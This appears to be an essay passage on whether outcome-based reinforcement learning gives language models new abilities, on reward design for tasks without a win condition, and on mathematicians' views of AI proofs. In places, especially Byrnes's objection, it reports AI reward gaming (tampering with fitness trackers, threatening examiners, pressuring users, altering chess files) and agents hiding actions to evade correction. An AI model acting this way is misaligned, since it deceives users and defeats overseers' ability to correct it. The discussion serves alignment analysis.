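Training nearly tripled the share of new problems that the model solved in one attempt (pass@1), but reduced the share it could solve in 256 attempts. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practice problems and only 3 on the new ones, so the later training seems mostly to have taught the model to solve those particular practice problems.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models that other groups had trained. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one original model solved 23 with enough attempts, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. They also checked whether the original models were just guessing the right answers. Among the hardest school-level problems that the original model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with correct reasoning.

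The narrowing was not universal. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared slightly raised pass@256 on new problems. Imitating a stronger model's solutions clearly raised pass@k at every k.

Pass@k can distinguish new ability from old only if k is limited. As the researchers acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. With unlimited attempts, AlphaGo Zero would also count as having learned nothing new, since its random starting network could in principle have played any game. The test is informative because k stays at a few hundred or a thousand, which is a number of attempts a developer can practically run.

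### Longer training and rare successes

One reply is that these training runs were too short. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that problems the model never solves are an obstacle because they provide no successful reasoning to reinforce. Whether training can teach the model something new therefore depends on how often the model happens to do it by chance.

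DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training included about 333,000 groups of 16 answers. If a new technique led to a right answer once in 1,000 attempts, about 5,300 groups would contain an example. If it did so once in a million attempts, about five groups would, and if it did so once in a billion, probably none would. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run had 57,600 groups of eight answers, so a technique that led to a right answer once in 1,000 attempts would appear in about 460 of them, and one that did so once in a million would probably appear in none.

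*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this idea in a small artificial world, where a model had to learn to switch its approach after failing. When few groups of attempts were likely to contain a success, training only strengthened the model's existing habits. Above a threshold, the model learned the new action and used it under other rules too. The researchers couldn't run the same experiment on a full language model.

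ProRL, the best-known method for longer training, uses more steps, a wider range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that both sides are right about different stages of training, because early training concentrates on solutions that already work, and prolonged training then explores further and adds new ones.

There is good evidence that training can make some new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through ordinary training. Some that the original model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When the model was trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, the total rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

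*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives a clearer case from a narrower task, in which a model that reads images had to find its way through mazes. Before training, the model never solved a maze with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

The newest large comparison found much less expansion. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including the second version of ProRL, with the models they had started from. Each model had eight attempts per problem and a limited number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words in which it writes. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

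- *Finishing* is answering before the tokens run out.
- *Reliability* is being right once the model has finished.
- *Reach* is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

Under tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On physics problems, it accounted for all of the ProRL model's gain at the token limit used in its training. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, nearly all of the gain came from reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five of those solutions held up on further attempts or a closer reading.

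These results suggest that RLVR, as used on the small models that outsiders can study, mostly improves reliability. They are weaker evidence about the leading models. The largest of Yang's 20 models had 32 billion parameters, and all of them started from models that could already reason at length, so they may have had less left to discover.

Better reliability can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 300 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed about once in five million attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 74% of the time. A test on single steps would show the gain in reliability but not the new ability to finish long proofs.

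### Results that experts didn't expect

The closest parallels to move 37 come from 2026, when language models settled research questions contrary to what most researchers expected. In February, GPT-5.2 helped show that a kind of particle interaction many physicists had thought impossible can happen (OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026)). GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for the interaction, another OpenAI model proved it, and the physicists who wrote the paper verified it.

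In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the proof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot and experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

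#### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. For decades, the best methods took time that grew roughly as n² for 3SUM and n³ for shortest paths. Two standard hypotheses were that no method could lower either exponent, and researchers used them as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

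Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, and the hypotheses ruled out any such reduction, however small. The methods have no practical benefit, since for a million numbers the exponent of 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, and the method has enormous fixed overhead.

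An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for that problem. It produced 16 million tokens during the session, without human input.

The algorithm adapts a 1982 matrix multiplication method to compute only the entries that the problem needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. The paper gets from this algorithm to 3SUM and shortest paths by using earlier translations between problems, which people had worked out mostly to show that the problems were hard.

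Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two researchers in September. They simplified and strengthened it, added further consequences and wrote the paper. An Anthropic model then proved the main results for whole numbers in Lean, along with every earlier result they depend on.

This is much stronger evidence than move 37, because a proof settles the question no matter who wrote it. But although experts had misjudged what was possible, they could still recognise the answer when they saw it, follow the proof and improve it.

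#### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that work since 1969 had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024. ω can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. An entry on *Matrix Multiplication* in a list of open problems, last checked in August 2026, calls this "the running conjecture".

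The true value is 9/4. When n is 1,000, ignoring constant factors, n³ is a billion operations, n^(9/4) is 5.6 million and n² is a million.

OpenAI published the two halves of the result separately. In October it released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of this half, some of them more general, and Shpilka (2026) explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

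In November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. The proof shows that a faster method could repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. Maier reports that the Lean version proves the exponent is 9/4 for methods that add, subtract and multiply. Unlike the Lean version, the written paper also allows division and shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions.

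The formal check matters because OpenAI's collection of machine-written mathematics also contains errors. In October the company withdrew three unformalised papers in another field after someone found a wrong sign.

#### Beyond what people can follow

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that *3-SAT*, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, needs time that grows exponentially with n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refutes it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, and the result has a proof in Lean, a proof checker. The paper's listing describes the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts". Lean has therefore certified a result that people don't yet fully understand.

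OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows the scale of some of this work. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. It also reported a dispute over how much people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

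### How much the reward contributed

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, language models have produced results beyond what experts believed, and sometimes beyond what experts can readily follow. It is much less clear that training on outcomes is the reason, because the labs have published little about how they trained these models. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams' paper describes the model behind the 3SUM result only as an "internal research model".

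Other causes could explain much of the success. The models had read the literature, and the 3SUM algorithm combined a method from 1982 with existing translations between problems. The models also used far more computation on one question than any of the pass@k studies did.

A lab with a proof checker can also run a model many times and publish only what passes. If each attempt at an open problem had a 1-in-500 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success. Discoveries of this kind depend on pass@k at a large k, and Yue and colleagues found that trained models do no better on that measure than the models they started from. The 2026 results therefore don't settle the dispute over RLVR. To settle it, a lab would have to give the model the same problems and the same amount of computing power before and after training.

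AlphaGo Zero's developers could answer the equivalent question, because whatever the program knew about Go beyond the rules came from its own games.

### From checkable tasks to other work

Training on checkable answers helps most on tasks similar to the training tasks. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero performed poorly at writing and at answering open questions. Its answers were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores. Mixing languages may have helped R1-Zero reach right answers, and its reward did not depend on readability.

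To make R1 good at other work, DeepSeek went back to training on examples and approval. It trained the model to imitate selected answers, including writing, and built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used this reward for only 400 of 1,700 steps because, *DeepSeek-R1* reports, longer use could teach the model to exploit it. This fits Karpathy's view that training against a model of people's preferences has to stop early. R1-Zero, by contrast, could train on checkable answers for 10,400 steps.

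Gains carry over to neighbouring subjects. Most of the models Yang studied had trained on mathematics and almost no physics. In all 16 cases where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish its answers, the trained model was more reliable on physics, by about 3 percentage points on average. But physics problems also have checkable answers, so this isn't evidence that gains carry over to tasks without them.

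Specification gaming can also carry over to other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more of it after training that included checkable rewards, even on tasks outside coding.

The leading models' uneven performance also suggests that transfer is limited. The six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November 2026, the same month OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Those were public models and may have been weaker than the ones behind the proofs. Still, although GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when people graded their work by hand.

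## Tasks with no agreed win condition

Epoch AI graded its models' work by hand because no program could check whether a report or a graphic was good enough. A task can lack a win condition for at least four reasons, and a better checking program would address only some of them.

| Why there is no win condition | Example | Would a better checker help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result comes too late or costs too much to observe | Advising someone on a job offer | Yes, if it predicts the result accurately |
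| A program can measure only part of the result | Refactoring code | Yes, if it measures the rest |
| The request is ambiguous | Summarising an article | Only after someone settles what the request means |
| People disagree about what is good | Writing a policy brief | No |

### Four tasks without a final score

Someone who asks whether to take a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never find out how the alternative would have gone. Developers could instead compare outcomes across many people. Suppose 60% of people who get one kind of advice are satisfied with their work two years later, and 55% of people who get another kind. Each group would need about 780 people for that gap to be twice its typical random error. A Go program can play that many games in minutes, but the developers would have to wait two years. A checker that predicted people's satisfaction from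 their first month would shorten the wait. Developers would still need to compare its predictions with real results from time to time, because training also rewards advice that the checker overrates.

*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does, usually to make it easier to change later. A test suite can check that the code still works, but a model could pass by leaving the code alone. If developers add a reward for shorter code, the model can compress clear code into dense lines that are hard to follow. A better check would be to give the old and new versions to separate groups of programmers, ask both groups to make the same ten changes, and compare how long they take and how many bugs they introduce. This is expensive, but it measures most of what people want from refactoring.

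A request to summarise an article about a drug trial could come from a patient who wants to know whether to ask for the drug, a pharmacist who needs the doses and side effects, or an investor who wonders whether regulators will approve it. Each of them could easily pick the more useful of two summaries. But the request omits who is asking, and no checker can recover that from the request alone, so the model has to ask the user or guess from the context.

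Suppose the policy brief is about whether a city should charge people for driving into the centre. Two councillors accept a forecast that the charge will cut traffic by a fifth and cost 3,000 low-paid workers £40 a month each, but they disagree about whether it is worthwhile. A checker could confirm every number in the brief without settling what it should recommend.

Training on ratings would settle it in favour of the majority. Suppose 55% of raters prefer briefs that support the charge. A reward model that predicts their votes perfectly scores those briefs 0.2 higher. If a model starts by supporting the charge in half its briefs, the formula used earlier for the approval-trained player implies that it would support the charge in 88% of them at s = 10 and 98% at s = 20, well above the 55% of raters who prefer such briefs. Developers could instead reward briefs that present both positions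 fairly, but that is also a choice about what a brief is for.

Many tasks have several of these problems at once. The person with the job offer may not have said whether money or free time matters more, and their family may disagree with them.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton write that reinforcement learning succeeded on closed problems with one precise reward, such as games, but not on open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. They propose basing the reward on measured consequences and letting users influence which measurements count.

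In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton say they think the world supplies plenty of measurements, including exam results, energy consumption, profits and heart rates. No single measurement would suit a general assistant, so they suggest a system with two levels. In the lower level, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward calculated from several measurements. In the upper level, a neural network chooses and combines those measurements to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the upper level adjusts the reward in response.

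Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend two plans, and the system measures changes in activity and sleep on a common scale. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Activity | Sleep | Reward with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard daily runs | +3 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Gentler exercise | +2 | +1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

With the first weights, the assistant learns to recommend hard daily runs. If the user then complains of exhaustion, the upper level gives sleep more weight, so a gentler plan gets a higher reward. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of independent learning this way.

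The proposal helps most with partial measurement and ambiguity, because more measurements cover more of the result and a user's complaints help clarify what the request meant. For slow results, Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent learn to predict consequences, such as how joining a gym would affect the user's sleep, but they accept that a new drug would still need trials that take time. The proposal helps least when people disagree, because it relies on the user's satisfaction, and the councillors' brief would affect thousands of people who never use the system.

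### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who suggested training AlphaZero against human opponents, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that agents trained this way could become extremely capable, but argues that Silver and Sutton haven't found a reward that would make such an agent do what people want.

Any measurement can rise without the user getting what they wanted. In Byrnes's examples, an agent could raise its step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or improve exam results by bribing or threatening the examiner. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this. If the shaken tracker scores +10 for activity and the user sleeps in for +1, the reward is 9.1 with the first weights in the table and 6.4 with the second, far more than either honest plan earns. Byrnes imagines a reward that combines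 100 such measurements, and argues that choosing the weights cleverly doesn't help if every choice rewards dangerous behaviour.

The user's satisfaction has the same weakness, because the system has to measure it somehow. An agent could pressure the user into giving good reports, or interfere with how the system collects them.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as managers change a target when they see employees gaming it. In their example, an agent making too many paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

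Byrnes expects this kind of correction to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough would treat correction as an obstacle, and might hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce that danger, though Byrnes notes it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Current experiments can't settle whether correction will eventually fail, because that depends on what future agents can do. Byrnes's more limited point, that measuring consequences doesn't settle which reward to choose, is already well supported. Agents have altered chess files and tried to meet sales quotas with invalid sales, and an agent with access to more of the world has more ways to raise its reward dishonestly. Correction also depends on someone noticing the problem. A user will notice exhaustion, but may not notice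 that their Spanish score rose because the assistant taught them only the question types on the exam.

Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing the approach. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training. The company doesn't appear to have said publicly how it will choose the system's rewards. That choice would matter even more than it does for a language model, because the system would have no habits learned from human text. Byrnes regards a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that it will behave well, since it gets most of its habits from such text.

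In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that programmers have to write these rewards in code, not in ordinary language. But code can call a language model to check whether an answer meets a standard written in English. In the original reply, Byrnes argues that putting a learned component inside the reward changes how the reward is gamed but doesn't prevent gaming.

### Checklists and model judges

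The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it for a mark from 1 to 10 and use the mark as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a *rubric*, a checklist written for the particular question. In one version of their method, the judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common error. A checklist whose only item is "matches the answer key" gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

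Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and two answers meet different items on this invented checklist:

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains how to work out a safe dose | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Doesn't recommend aspirin | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Suggests ways to keep the child comfortable | 0.3 | yes | no |
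| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Both answers get 1.9 out of 2.9, although A leaves out the only essential item. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle in this way. Their best results came from giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for a single overall mark, which lets the judge decide how to weigh the items.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with the group comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors. In one experiment, they compared several sources of reward, using about 3,500 of these conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing.

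| Training method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a checklist raised the score by about 8 points over the judge's mark alone, and adding both raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest checklist method was significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. A model could write the checklists, but they worked better when it could see a good answer.

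In the main experiments, training with checklists gave a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with the judge's mark alone. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results, so some of that gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A multiple-choice science test avoids most of this problem because it has an answer key. The relative gain on that test was up to 7%, which would raise a score of 30% to about 32%. This is better evidence that the training improved the model's knowledge or reasoning, but the effect is small.

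Human judgment enters this reward in several places. Experts or stronger models wrote the reference answers, the researchers chose the weights, and the judge itself learned from human text. Checklists make that judgment easier to inspect and reuse than a reward model that outputs only a number does, but they don't remove the limit that Silver and Sutton object to. For example, a 2015 checklist for Go openings might well have listed invading the corner at 3-3 too early as an error.

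Later methods combine checklists with other kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which answer keys for closed questions and checklists for open ones worked better together than either did alone. It also describes checklists that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use expert-guided checklists to train agents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit the gap between producing a good answer and recognising one.

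Checklists therefore reduce the problem of partial measurement but don't remove it. They can also help with an ambiguous request if whoever writes the checklist knows what the user meant. Where people disagree, whoever chooses the checklist's items and weights makes the decision. A checklist for the city's brief could make "considers the cost to low-paid workers" essential or optional, and the councillors would argue about that choice instead.

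### What mathematicians want from a proof

Even in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof without human judgment, a correct proof may not be the whole goal. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, published their text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

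The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people had to find new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, sometimes until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists say AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper explanation or credit to earlier work, and that producing answers ever faster could damage the field. They also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems.

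Lean accepted a proof for the 3-SAT algorithm that people only partly understood, so having a proof doesn't guarantee understanding it. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, gives a larger example. OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October, and Calegari says they barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a major research programme in number theory. He argues that solving all of those problems would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry.

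In the medallists' view, mathematics has a goal that Lean can only partly measure. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests also rewarding "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. A reader can ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from, and Sanderson thinks the answer is close enough to yes or no to be useful. That question would be a reasonable item on a checklist. But he also says there will never be an equivalent of Lean for such explanations, because human understanding is hard to define.

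Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that perhaps his main reason is that mathematicians don't all have the same goal. Some solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this range, and he doesn't want to tell many of them, including himself, that their attitude is wrong. He also worries that the dispute could divide mathematicians bitterly.

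If Gowers is right, mathematics has the councillors' problem as well as a measurement problem, because even a perfect test of understanding wouldn't show how much understanding should count compared with a solution.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is more critical. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups takes thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, so Nguyen sees verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he regards that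 as a discovery rather than a loss.

Nguyen also compares AI with satellite navigation, which made it easy to find longitude, once a major scientific challenge. The comparison works best for people who need only the answer, such as a sailor who wants to know where the ship is, or an engineer who may just need to know that a theorem is true. It works less well for a mathematician who wanted to know why the theorem is true. Nguyen expects people to study the machines' proofs and work out what is worth understanding, but a reward for accepted proofs doesn't make those proofs easy to study.

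### Could other fields adopt a win condition?

The rules of Go are a convention. People could have decided that whoever captures the most stones wins, and a program could have learned that game instead. So perhaps mathematicians, advisers and policy analysts could also agree on what counts as a win in their fields, and train models on that.

Fields can adopt such rules, and mathematics has partly done so. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, jokes that the profession gives no points for definitions, takes points away for explaining things and gives the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems. Levent Doğan, who wrote the second response in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. But he finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

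The rules of Go define what winning is, so they can't measure it wrongly. Players may also want to enjoy the game or learn from it, but those aims don't decide who won. Most fields, however, had a purpose before anyone proposed a rule for measuring success, and the rule may not match that purpose. A doctor can meet every target while the patients get worse, and we can tell that the targets were wrong because we wanted the patients to get better. Agreeing on a rule in medicine would give a model something definite to learn, but it wouldn't make the rule a good measure of health.

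How much would be lost depends on how closely the rule matches the original purpose. These are possible rules for the tasks in this section:

| Task | Possible win condition | What it would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refactoring code | Programmers make ten set changes faster | Changes that nobody thought to include |
| Summarising an article | Readers can answer more of a fixed set of questions | Anything the questions don't cover |
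| Advising on a job offer | Higher salary two years later | Interesting work, free time and family |
| Writing a policy brief | The council adopts the recommendation | Whether the recommendation was a good one |
| Mathematics | Lean accepts more proofs of open problems | Explanations, definitions and new questions |

The rule for refactoring would leave out little that matters, so developers could reasonably train on it. The rule for policy briefs would reward persuasive briefs, including misleading ones, and a model that became superhuman at satisfying it could make the council's decisions worse.

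If mathematics were scored by the number of accepted proofs, it would still produce true and useful theorems, which would suit people who mainly want problems solved. Those who care more about understanding would lose most. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes William Thurston's remark that mathematicians aren't trying to meet "some abstract production quota". Failed attempts would also score zero, even useful ones. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but found patterns in the differences between successive powers that helped him understand later lessons much better.

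The rule would also affect what work people choose to do. Gowers later spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. In an interview that Sanderson quotes, he said winning the Fields Medal makes people feel freer to take on work like this. A younger mathematician whose career depended on a count of new proofs would have had good reason to turn it down.
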